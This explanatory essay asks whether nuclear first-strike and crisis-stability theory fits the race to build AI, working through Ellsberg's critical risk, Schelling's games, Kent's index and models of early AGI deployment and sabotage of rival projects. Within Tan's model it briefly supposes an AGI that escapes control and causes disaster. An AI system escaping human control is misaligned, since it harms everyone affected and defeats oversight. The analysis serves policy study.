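# Crisis stability: does nuclear first-strike theory describe the race to build AI?

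## What crisis stability means, and what could count as a first strike in an AI race

Nuclear strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side has reason to strike first, even when each thinks conflict is likely. American analysts developed the idea during the 1950s, after they noticed that a government that expected an attack and doubted its own weapons would survive might start a nuclear war it did not want. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed this reasoning to argue that AI companies and governments may release dangerous systems too early, or attack one another's projects, for fear of coming second.

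### The nuclear problem

The word "stability" came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium is one that recovers from a disturbance. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to develop the theory, recalls in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that twelve years of the nuclear age passed before a government committee recognised the central point, that a threat to retaliate deters only if the retaliatory force can survive the attack.

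In the early 1950s the American nuclear force probably could not have survived a Soviet first strike and retaliated. The United States could deliver atomic bombs only by aircraft, and its war plan sent many of the bombers to overseas bases within Soviet reach, where they were parked close together near fuel tanks and repair shops. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers on those bases. Moving the bombers there prepared them for war but also made them easier to destroy. Early long-range missiles had a similar weakness, because fuelling them could take longer than a Soviet missile took to arrive.

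*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1959) argued that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, so that striking first brings no advantage. A count of weapons does not measure this capability. A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten aircraft stood at ten separate, heavily sheltered sites, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale. Commanders would also have to be able to decide to retaliate and pass on the order, and the surviving weapons would then have to reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy their targets.

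The one quick remedy for a government without such forces was to launch as soon as it had warning of an attack. President Eisenhower accepted this, reasoning that bombers in the air could be recalled, but if the force "stayed on the ground it might never get off". But the warning might be false, and there was little time to check it. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained about American flights over the Arctic and pointed out that meteors and electronic disturbances produced images on Soviet radars too. If Soviet bombers also took off at such moments, the two fleets would see each other over the ice and each would conclude that the other was attacking. Wohlstetter compared two vulnerable nuclear forces to gunfighters in a Western whose only reasonable hope of surviving is to shoot first.

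Missile submarines could reduce the pressure to strike first because an attacker could not find them. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, argued that such a force would "gain time to think in periods of tension". Burke had the Navy's budget to defend, but his argument applies to either side, and strategists came to want Soviet forces to be safe from attack as well. When senators asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara why the United States should welcome invulnerable Soviet weapons, he answered that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they thought themselves open to attack.

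The historical chapter in Colby and Gerson shows a gap in this reasoning. American analysts knew how their own government would probably react to signs of an attack, but they had almost no evidence about Soviet thinking. They assumed, perhaps correctly, that Soviet leaders would reason in the same way. Anyone who applies the theory to software companies or the Chinese government makes a similar assumption about different people.

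### Arms races, deterrence and the timing of attack

Strategists use "stability" loosely, but James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, defines a stable crisis narrowly in Colby and Gerson as one in which neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to do so. Under this definition, beliefs, bad advice, emotion and poor communication can make a crisis unstable, just as hardware can. An attack made for conquest is not evidence of crisis instability, and Schelling never held that fear was the only way a nuclear war could start.

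Arms-race stability, as Acton defines it, exists when neither side has an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that the opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Crisis stability can hold even when arms-race stability does not. Two states may compete for years to build submarines that protect their ability to retaliate, without either gaining a reason to strike first. Much of what newspapers call the AI race, with its ever larger data centres and orders for chips, looks more like this competition in building than like a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

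Deterrence is a broader concept still. It means discouraging an opponent from some act by making the act look futile or likely to do them more harm than good. It can conflict with stability. For decades the United States promised to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, to defend allies who faced larger conventional armies. Elbridge Colby argues in the same volume that if no one ever had a reason to use nuclear weapons first, that promise would lose its credibility and a conventional war might start to look safe. The German chancellor Helmut Schmidt pressed this concern on Washington in the late 1970s.

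RAND's *Striking First* (2006) uses "preemption" only for acting first because a rival's move appears imminent, and gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the standard case. A state attacks preventively when it expects its rival to be stronger later and prefers to fight now, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981 and the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003. International law accepts true preemption as self-defence but usually rejects prevention.

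Leaders considering a preemptive or preventive attack have to judge how certain an enemy attack is and how much better it would be to strike first than to be struck. Schelling and the analyst Daniel Ellsberg put this judgement into mathematical form. Military advantage does not always decide the matter. In October 1973, Israel saw considerable military advantage in striking Egypt first but held back because of the political consequences. Crisis stability concerns preemption much more than prevention, since a state can launch a preventive attack when there is no crisis and it expects no attack for years.

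### Who is racing, and with what

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and running the most capable models requires compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples.

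Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment gives customers or the public access to it. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model itself, perhaps to write code for its successor, and outsiders may not learn of it. Before deploying a model, a developer can run safety tests for dangerous abilities (such as skill at designing biological weapons), misbehaviour, and safeguards that users can get around. Testing takes time, and a developer that fears a rival has a motive to shorten it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that commercial rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

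In most of this literature, the race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, adds the ability to self-improve to the definition, because this ability leads enthusiasts to predict explosive economic growth and transformed armies soon after AGI arrives.

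The AI race involves two rivalries. Companies compete for customers, staff and investment, mostly within one country and under one legal system, while the United States and China compete for power. These rivalries only partly overlap, since private firms own much of the American effort while the Chinese one is, in Mueller's description, more centrally controlled. RAND (2026) likens national competition in AI to a pentathlon, in which developing AGI is one event and gaining military power from AI and adopting it across the economy are others. China may not want to be first to AGI. Mueller suggests it could let American firms pay for the pioneering work and count on putting the technology to better use. A government with that strategy would feel little pressure to move first for fear that its rival would.

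### Three meanings of "striking first"

In an AI race people use the language of first strikes for three different acts, and only two of them are attacks.

The loosest use of "first strike" covers deploying a powerful model before a rival does. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes an incentive for "preemption" in the race to AGI, meaning the launch of "an unfinished, unsafe AGI system" so that the other side cannot deploy first. It places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the rival's success more. The players can be companies as well as governments. A company whose rival launches first may lose sales, users and investors, but it still has its weights, chips and engineers, and it can release its own model afterwards. The launch itself destroys none of the other side's assets, and if the system proves unsafe, the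 harm may fall on people on neither side.

The Lowy argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the winner's lead is almost permanent and fatal to the loser. If the loser can catch up, a hurried launch would still be reckless, but it would not disarm the loser. A RAND model of the AGI race describes the decision more plainly. States choose whether to accelerate development by weighing the perceived benefit of a first-mover advantage against the perceived risks of the technology.

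Sabotaging or attacking a rival's AI project is a different act. Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists the possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them. The means include missiles, cyberattacks, assassination and covert sabotage. Mueller focuses mainly on states but says companies might also attack commercial rivals. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, had called for the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* adds that Stokes considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. Proponents of Mutual Assured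 AI Malfunction (MAIM) hope instead that the threat of sabotage will deter bids for AI dominance.

The victim of a successful attack loses chips, buildings, perhaps people, and months or years of progress. It also loses the model if no copy of the weights survives elsewhere. A nuclear-armed state keeps its missiles and submarines, which are not in the data centre, so it can retaliate even if its AI project is destroyed. A company has no such forces and must turn to its government or the courts. Nuclear strategists would call most of these attacks preventive, since the attacker fears what the project will become. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a remedy derived from Cold War strategy, which is to make the AI industry resilient enough to absorb disruption and to prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled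 forces.

Those forces matter in the remaining meaning of a first strike, an attack on a rival state with AI-made weapons or cyber tools. The attacker might use AI to track submarines or to break into the systems that leaders use to command their forces. The victim could lose its ability to retaliate, which makes this the closest counterpart to the attack that Wohlstetter feared. But the political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to give any leader high confidence in a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear state. No one can rehearse such an operation under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and cut critical systems off from outside networks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reaches a similar conclusion even about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Fearon still sees some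 danger in a severe crisis, when each side fears the other's first move. Mueller's point that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct, makes that danger harder to dismiss.

The prospect of one act can motivate another. A government that expects a rival's AI to produce decisive weapons has a reason to sabotage the project now, and a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to deploy early. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether a state that is ahead or behind might be tempted to go to war, either to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to others. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats these acts separately, starting with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other and then adding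 "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes.

Whether nuclear theory fits the AI race depends on facts about AI, not on the vocabulary the two share. The first is how much better it is to be first than second, and how long the lead lasts. The second is whether fear of a rival's launch makes a developer launch sooner, or whether it would have hurried anyway for the money. Owners may also have to consider which of their assets will be stolen, destroyed or out of date if they hold them back. The fit also depends on how much time there is between learning of a rival's move and the last moment when a response is still useful, and whether safety testing can be done in that time. Two further questions are harder to answer for AI than for missiles: what rivals can see of each other's progress when companies guard it as a trade secret, and how an inspector or a bomber crew would tell a military data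 centre from one that serves hospitals and banks.

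## How nuclear theory calculates the pressure to strike first

Between 1958 and 1960, Schelling and Ellsberg calculated how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking first becomes better than waiting.

### Ellsberg's critical risk

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, focused mainly on the Soviet decision whether to strike, since American forces existed to influence it. He assigned a value to each of three outcomes for the Soviet Union: v11 if neither side launches an all-out attack, v21 if the Soviet Union strikes first, and v12 if the United States strikes first. The values express a leader's preferences among gambles, so they can cover prestige and survival in office as well as casualties. The leader also estimates q, the probability that the United States will attack during some period if the Soviet Union waits.

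Waiting brings v11 with probability 1 − q and v12 with probability q. Striking brings v21, whatever the United States was about to do. The two options are equally good when q equals

q* = (v11 − v21) / (v11 − v12)

Ellsberg called this probability, q*, the critical risk. A leader does better to strike first if an attack seems more likely than q*, and otherwise to wait. Suppose the leader values peace at 100, striking first at 40 and being struck at 0. The critical risk is then 60/100, or 0.6, so the leader does better to wait unless the probability of an American attack seems higher than 0.6.

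The formula separates two ways deterrence can fail. One is that peace becomes so bad that war looks no worse. Ellsberg did not think nuclear weapons ruled this out. Losses in a limited war, defecting allies or an uprising at home would all lower v11, and with it the critical risk, even if nobody had moved a missile. If the value of peace in the example drops from 100 to 80, the critical risk drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

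Deterrence can also fail when peace is far better than any war, because striking first is still better than being struck. The gap between v21 and v12 is the first-strike advantage, and it is wide when American forces are very vulnerable. A Soviet leader might then attack on quite ambiguous evidence, which any warning system sometimes produces. If the gap closes, q* rises to 1, and the leader would rather wait even if certain that an attack was coming. Ellsberg therefore favoured missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles, which made a Soviet first strike less rewarding without adding much to what the United States could achieve by striking first.

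Ellsberg tested the scheme on a proposal to station medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles were slow to fire, fixed in place and poorly protected. Their supporters argued that any addition to the American arsenal would make a Soviet attack less attractive. Ellsberg agreed that v21 would fall, but only slightly, because Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy the new missiles without warning. If the United States fired first, however, the new missiles would do great damage, so v12 would fall sharply.

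Ellsberg gave only the directions of these changes, so the numbers here extend the earlier example. If the value of a Soviet first strike falls from 40 to 38 and the value of being struck falls from 0 to −50, the Soviet critical risk drops from 0.6 to 62/150, or about 0.41. If the United States started with the same values and the missiles raise the value of its own first strike from 40 to 60, its critical risk drops from 0.6 to 0.4. Soviet leaders also have reason to raise their estimate of q, because they can see that the Americans now have more to gain by attacking. Weapons bought to strengthen deterrence would thus have made each side more willing to attack if it suspected the other was about to.

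Herman Kahn, another RAND analyst, saw a benefit that this reasoning leaves out, which is that the threat of a strong American first strike might discourage the Soviet Union from lesser aggression that could provoke one. Ellsberg objected to relying on such a threat, but accepted that anyone who valued it would have to weigh it against the risk of an all-out Soviet attack. His framework used American guesses for the Soviet values. He did not expect it to settle such disputes, and described it as at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

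### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Ellsberg took the leader's estimate of the enemy's intentions as given. Schelling (1958) had already asked, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, where such an estimate comes from and whether mutual fear could lead two sides into a war that neither wanted. Schelling (1960) opens the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. Two business partners who each suspect the other of planning to steal the firm's money are in the same position.

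A small initial danger of attack seems bound to grow as each player reacts to the other's suspicion. Schelling tried to find out whether it would if both players were rational. He first assigned a probability to each layer of suspicion, but gave this up because nothing connected one layer to the next. He then assumed a single probability for each player, that it attacks when it has no good reason to. The player might be irrational, it might launch by accident, or others might have misjudged what it wants. Both players know both probabilities. Each values the outcomes as follows (the symbols are Ellsberg's, with v22 added for when both attack).

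| Outcome for one player | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | v11 | 1 |
| It attacks while the other waits | v21 | 0.5 |
| It waits while the other attacks | v12 | −0.5 |
| Both attack | v22 | 0 |

With four outcomes the threshold becomes

q* = (v11 − v21) / [(v11 − v21) + (v22 − v12)]

v11 − v21 is what a government loses by attacking an opponent who would have kept the peace, and v22 − v12 is what it loses by waiting when the opponent attacks. Both equal 0.5 here, so the threshold is 0.5. Ellsberg's formula gives one third for the same values because it includes the full benefit of surprise even when both sides attack at the same moment. The two formulas agree when v22 equals v21. How much a government must fear an attack before it strikes first therefore depends partly on what it believes would happen if both sides launched together, which nobody has experienced.

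Suppose each player has a 0.2 chance of attacking without good reason. If both decide to wait, each has an expected payoff of 0.64, allowing for the chance that one or both attack anyway. Deciding to attack an opponent who has decided to wait has an expected payoff of only 0.4. Both therefore decide to wait, and each knows that the other will do the same. Each player's chance of attacking stays at 0.2, because knowing about the risk does not increase it.

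The result reverses when each player's probability is 0.8. Attacking a waiting opponent is then worth 0.1 and joint waiting only 0.04, so both attack at once. If one player's probability is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2, the more dangerous player would still prefer joint waiting, worth 0.46, to attacking a waiting opponent, worth 0.4. But the safer player has good reason to attack, and the more dangerous player foresees this and attacks too.

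In this model, the players' fears do not escalate. Either the original danger makes at least one side attack, and war is certain, or it does not, and neither side has further cause for alarm. Small changes in that danger matter only near the threshold for attack, where they can make war certain. If one probability is fixed at 0.2 and the other rises to just under 0.5, the players' expected values are about 0.25 and 0.55. A slight further rise reduces both to zero.

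Schelling ruled out spirals of fear by assuming players who follow a fixed rule for choosing and can see each other's probabilities, but he did not conclude that such spirals were imaginary. If a frightened person becomes more likely to shoot without ever deciding to, and the other person can see this, each makes the other more nervous. A committee can behave the same way when its members have different thresholds and the result depends on who turns up to vote. An imperfect warning system can also bring the spiral back if each side responds to danger by accepting a higher risk of false alarms. The all-or-nothing result therefore applies to a narrower case than a real crisis, but it does show that mutual suspicion alone does not force rational governments into war. There must also be a large enough danger to begin with, or a decision process that turns fear into carelessness.

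### Repeated turns and a better alarm for the enemy

In another version of the game, the players take turns, and a player who has decided to hold back still attacks with probability P on each turn. Over n turns, the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − (1 − P)^n. If P is 0.1, this chance is 0.47 over six turns and 0.52 over seven. A player who faces seven more of the opponent's turns therefore attacks at the first opportunity, although the risk from any single turn would not justify it.

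Schelling applied the threshold from the simultaneous game to this one, but players who move in turn cannot attack at the same moment. Without that outcome, the threshold for these values is Ellsberg's one third, and the accumulated risk passes it at the fourth turn. With either threshold, the pressure is greatest at the start, when all the dangerous turns lie ahead, and it eases as they pass without an attack. The risk also builds up only if each turn adds new danger. Schelling found that dividing a fixed total danger among more turns makes no difference.

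One consequence for policy is that a player can gain by making its opponent harder to surprise. In one of Schelling's examples, player C has a 0.6 chance of attacking without good reason and player R has a 0.2 chance. The danger from C exceeds R's threshold of 0.5, so R attacks. C expects this and attacks too, and both get 0. If C had an alarm so good that R could never catch it unprepared, an attack would be worth nothing to R, so R would wait and C could count on that. R's expected value would rise to 0.08 and C's to 0.56.

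R is better off because it has lost a weapon it would have felt obliged to use. If C could not afford the alarm, R would gain by paying for it. Schelling compares the players to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they cannot do business.

By the same reasoning, accurate missiles aimed at military targets look threatening because they give their owner a reason to fire first. They are most valuable before the enemy has launched. A missile that can destroy cities but cannot hit the enemy's missiles gives no such reason. Schelling observed that measures against surprise attack therefore aim to protect weapons rather than people, and in particular the weapons that do the most harm to people.

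### An index for comparing arsenals

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general working at RAND, tried to measure these pressures in the actual American and Soviet forces. He had long been uneasy about the usual test of deterrence, which compared the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked with the damage it would suffer if it did nothing. The test counted the damage from doing nothing as zero, so deterrence always looked secure. In a crisis, though, a government that does nothing may be attacked. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) instead compared how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike.

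Kent describes the method in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008. The attacker uses part of its force to destroy enemy weapons, starting with the most rewarding targets, such as submarines in port, then bombers on the ground and missiles in their silos. Both sides aim their remaining weapons at the other's population, industry and leadership. Each extra warhead adds less damage than the one before. Kent estimated that 2,000 warheads could destroy about 80 percent of what the United States valued, but only about 55 percent of what the Soviet Union valued.

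The cost of a war to either side is then

cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

with damage as a share from 0 to 1. The weight of 0.3 reflects a judgement that governments care more about protecting themselves than about hurting the enemy. Kent and Thaler turned the costs into a single number in 1989, a year after the original study. For each side they divided the cost of going first by the cost of going second, and they multiplied the two ratios. An index of 1 means that neither side gains anything by striking first. An index near 0 means that at least one side could escape almost unharmed if it did.

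Suppose that whichever side strikes first suffers 60 percent damage and inflicts 80 percent. Its cost is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.66. The other side's cost is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.92. Each ratio is about 0.72 and the index is about 0.51.

If peace has zero cost, the cost of striking first divided by the cost of striking second equals Ellsberg's critical risk in the version with three outcomes, and the index is the product of the two sides' critical risks. The assumption that peace has zero cost is least reliable in a crisis. A government that expects to lose its allies or its hold on power even without a war has a lower critical risk than the index implies. Kent used the index mainly to rank alternative forces and did not treat any particular value as proof of safety.

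### Why basing mattered more than numbers

Kent and colleagues judged the forces of the late 1980s fairly stable. They found that cutting the number of weapons would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because stability depended more on the types of weapon and how each side based them than on the totals. An agreement that removed submarines without sending a larger share of the remaining ones to sea would weaken each side's ability to retaliate, and so would a ban on mobile land-based missiles. Kent's team also found, but decided not to emphasise, that missiles a country hid in breach of a treaty could make a first strike less likely, because the enemy could not target them.

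*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), a study from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, shows why missile design matters and where the claim about numbers needs qualifying. It models two equal forces of 1,000 missiles, in which each warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying its target. The ratio of first-strike to second-strike costs was about 0.6 with three warheads on each missile and close to 1 with one. The ratio is lower with three because an attacker can destroy several enemy warheads for each one it uses, an advantage that single-warhead missiles don't provide.

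The American government accepted this argument. Its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review supported removing extra warheads from land-based missiles to reduce each side's incentive to strike first (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). However, very deep cuts did help in Canavan's model, which contains only vulnerable missiles. When Canavan cut each force to 100 missiles, the three-warhead missiles came within about 10 percent of the single-warhead ones on the stability measure.

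Kent calculated that sending submarines to sea and readying bombers early in a crisis makes war less likely, contrary to the common view that putting nuclear forces on alert brings war closer. These steps leave the side that takes them better off if it waits, and leave the enemy worse off if it strikes first. But the enemy may take the preparations as a sign of attack, and the index has no term for that. Kent acknowledged this limit and used "first-strike stability" only for what the forces themselves contribute, leaving stress, bad information and misread intentions to the wider subject of crisis stability.

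The calculations gave similarly awkward results for missile defence, which President Reagan had proposed in 1983 as a way out of mutual vulnerability. In one hypothetical case, each country could intercept 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union struck first, the United States would have 3,800 warheads left on its missiles, and Soviet defences could stop them all. If the United States struck first, 3,200 Soviet warheads would get through in reply. The Soviet Union would therefore be safe from American missiles only if it attacked first. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that nationwide defences generally weakened stability when they competed with the other side's missiles, though a small system against accidental launches or third countries might not. Kent recalls showing the results to an official of the missile defence programme, who said the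 programme wanted to be at a point close to the least stable part of the chart.

### What leaders do with the numbers

All these calculations assume a leader who compares costs and probabilities. Paul Davis, a RAND colleague of Kent's, thought such calculations received too much weight. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), he wrote short scenarios in which a leader might plausibly order a first strike, and compared them with psychological research on errors of judgement. Most of the scenarios involved desperation and fatalism. A leader might decide that total war was inevitable, or that the enemy was almost certain to attack, and act on that conviction without weighing the alternatives.

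In Ellsberg's terms, such a leader has let q jump towards 1. People under stress also tend to focus on the worst case for an option they are rejecting and the best case for one they desperately want, which distorts v12 and v21. A critical risk of 0.7 gives little protection if a leader's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in an afternoon. The study was exploratory, and Davis admitted that nobody can test models of nuclear decisions against experience. He also saw some grounds for optimism, because political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations and most seek a range of advice.

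His suggested remedy still fits the formula. He suggests that advisers keep reminding leaders that even a first strike would not save the country. A leader who believes this sees little difference between striking first and striking second, so the critical risk approaches 1.

### First-strike advantage without instability

The political scientist Robert Powell also challenged the theory, but he kept its assumption that the players are rational. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games in which striking first is better than being struck. He showed that when four general conditions all hold, nobody strikes and the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero, however large the first-strike advantage. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on this advantage, which is only one of several things that determine stability.

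Crisis stability also depends on the number of players. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009), a chapter from a 1990 book, relaxes the assumption that there are only two nuclear superpowers. With M superpowers, a crisis remains completely stable if the probability of war needed to justify a first strike is greater than (M − 1)/M. This threshold is one half for two powers, two thirds for three and four fifths for five.

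Only one power can strike first, so two governments whose estimates agree cannot both think the other is more likely than not to do it. If each will attack only when it puts that probability above one half, at least one of them will wait. The other can work this out, and then has no first strike to fear. With three powers, each could reasonably see a two-thirds chance that one of the other two will strike first, so the threshold has to be higher to keep them all from attacking. The argument fails if the governments' estimates differ, because each may then be convinced that the other is the likely attacker.

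Which countries would side together also matters in a crisis among several nuclear powers. In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, Best and Bracken (1995) extended the measurement of first-strike incentives to all the major nuclear countries in every possible coalition.

Powell's result is consistent with Schelling's. Each of Schelling's players has some chance of attacking by accident or from madness, and that chance gives rise to the remaining risk of attack. A game in which the probability of war is zero can contain no such chance. Schelling's example would also fail Powell's requirement of a threshold above one half, because its threshold is one half or one third, depending on the formula. A crisis may still stay peaceful without meeting Powell's conditions, which are sufficient for stability but not necessary.

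Later work in game theory has narrowed the circumstances in which one side's aggression provokes the other's. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) used a simple bargaining game and found that when the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large, a player becomes more willing to fight as its opponent does. Otherwise, the opponent's willingness to fight makes the player less willing.

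## Deploying before a rival: what the models of AI races show

Several economists and policy researchers have built models in which the "strike" is deploying a powerful AI system before a rival does. They disagree about whether fear of a disaster would hold the players back, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the rival will do.

### Deploying at an expected loss

The phrase "suicide region", which the Lowy article applied to Washington and Beijing, has an exact meaning in a model of two states racing to AGI by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The first state to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its AGI is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π the AGI escapes control and causes a disaster that costs each state D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected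 payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever the prize exceeds the preemption threshold, I/[(1 − 2S)π], which does not depend on D. A state with no rival would instead compare deploying with doing nothing, and would deploy only if the prize exceeded the survival threshold, [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which rises with D.

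Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AGI has a 0.6 chance of being safe, each state would lose 200 in a disaster, and the follower gets nothing. The prize then lies between the preemption threshold of about 17 and the survival threshold of 150, a range Tan calls the suicide region. A state expects to lose 30 if it deploys and 80 if its rival deploys instead, so it deploys.

When the follower gets nothing, the width of this region (the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold) is (1 − π)D/π. It grows from 133 to 667 if D rises from 200 to 1,000. Tan's proof subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order and so gets the sign wrong, but the region does widen. With a larger disaster, some deployments that used to be worth the risk no longer are, but states still make them. The larger disaster does not make states deploy for prizes they would previously have passed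 up.

The preemption threshold depends on the probability of disaster but not on its size. If the AGI had only a 0.05 chance of being safe, the threshold would be 200, and neither state would deploy for a prize of 100 because the chance of collecting it would be too small.

Tan assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the example, a state without a rival would wait to deploy until π reached 0.7 if D were 200, or about 0.92 if D were 1,000. If π is 0.6 after a year of research, Tan's curve implies that the state would need about four more months to reach 0.7, or about 21 more months to reach 0.92. A state that deploys early to preempt its rival loses that time for safety research.

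### When a larger disaster deters

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back survives. Waiting is then worth about zero, and the threshold for attacking is [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. A more destructive war raises this threshold, as does a credible second-strike capability, which makes π small. Tan sees no equivalent in the AGI race, because a safe AGI would give the winner complete dominance and an unsafe one would ruin both sides.

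The comparison also changes what the rival does. The nuclear state in Tan's example expects no attack if it waits, while the AGI developer is sure that its rival will deploy. Ellsberg's critical risk covers everything between these extremes. Tan does not calculate it, but the payoffs in the model supply most of the necessary values. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if this state waits, and suppose that the follower gets nothing and that mutual waiting is worth 0. Deploying then has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I, and waiting has one of −q(1 − π)D. The two are equal when q is

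q* = 1 − (πV − I)/[(1 − π)D]

| Expected payoff | D = 200 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying | −30 | −350 |
| Waiting while the rival deploys | −80 | −400 |
| Waiting while the rival also waits | 0 | 0 |
| Critical risk, q* | 0.375 | 0.875 |

A larger disaster therefore does deter a state from deploying, unless its rival is nearly certain to deploy. Setting q to 1 gives Tan's result for AGI, and setting it to 0 gives the nuclear threshold. A state that deploys gives up the chance that neither side would have deployed, and that chance is worth more when the disaster would be worse. D seems not to matter if we look only at the first-strike advantage, which is 50 in both columns. Powell criticized nuclear strategists for focusing too narrowly on that advantage, and his criticism applies here too.

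Holding back can be the better choice only if the disaster is still large compared with the prize. In the example, deploying is better whatever the rival does if D is below 125. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. At that level of risk, with no development cost and a winner who takes everything, the formula for q* gives a positive critical risk only if a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

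Valuing mutual waiting at 0 also makes losing to a safe AGI look no worse than if both sides had waited, because the follower gets 0 in either case. Yet Tan describes that follower as losing its sovereignty. If domination by the rival has a payoff of −100 instead, the critical risk drops from 0.375 to 0.21 for the smaller disaster and from 0.875 to 0.76 for the larger. Fear of domination therefore makes early deployment more attractive, but the larger disaster still deters it more than the smaller one does.

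The risk that a rival deploys also builds up over a long wait, as in Schelling's game of repeated turns. With D at 1,000, a developer would need those 21 extra months of safety research. If the rival has a 5 percent chance of deploying in any month, the chance that it deploys within 21 months is 66 percent, which is below the critical risk. At 10 percent a month, it is 89 percent, and the developer does better to deploy at once. This assumes that the rival's system gets no safer in the meantime.

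The dispute is therefore about how high q is. Tan treats a rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred" and points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of disaster. But they might have done the same if their leaders had thought a disaster unlikely, or if the companies had wanted the revenue. Racing to train better models is also weaker evidence about q than a decision to deploy an AGI that its own developer thinks has a 40 percent chance of causing ruin. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that developers who are racing may be wrong to think that speed serves even their selfish interests.

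### Restraint that depends on trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves the rival's choice open. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first, but one that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which stands for loss of control, misuse or war.

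A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected prize and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint is as stable as mutual acceleration and both countries prefer restraint.

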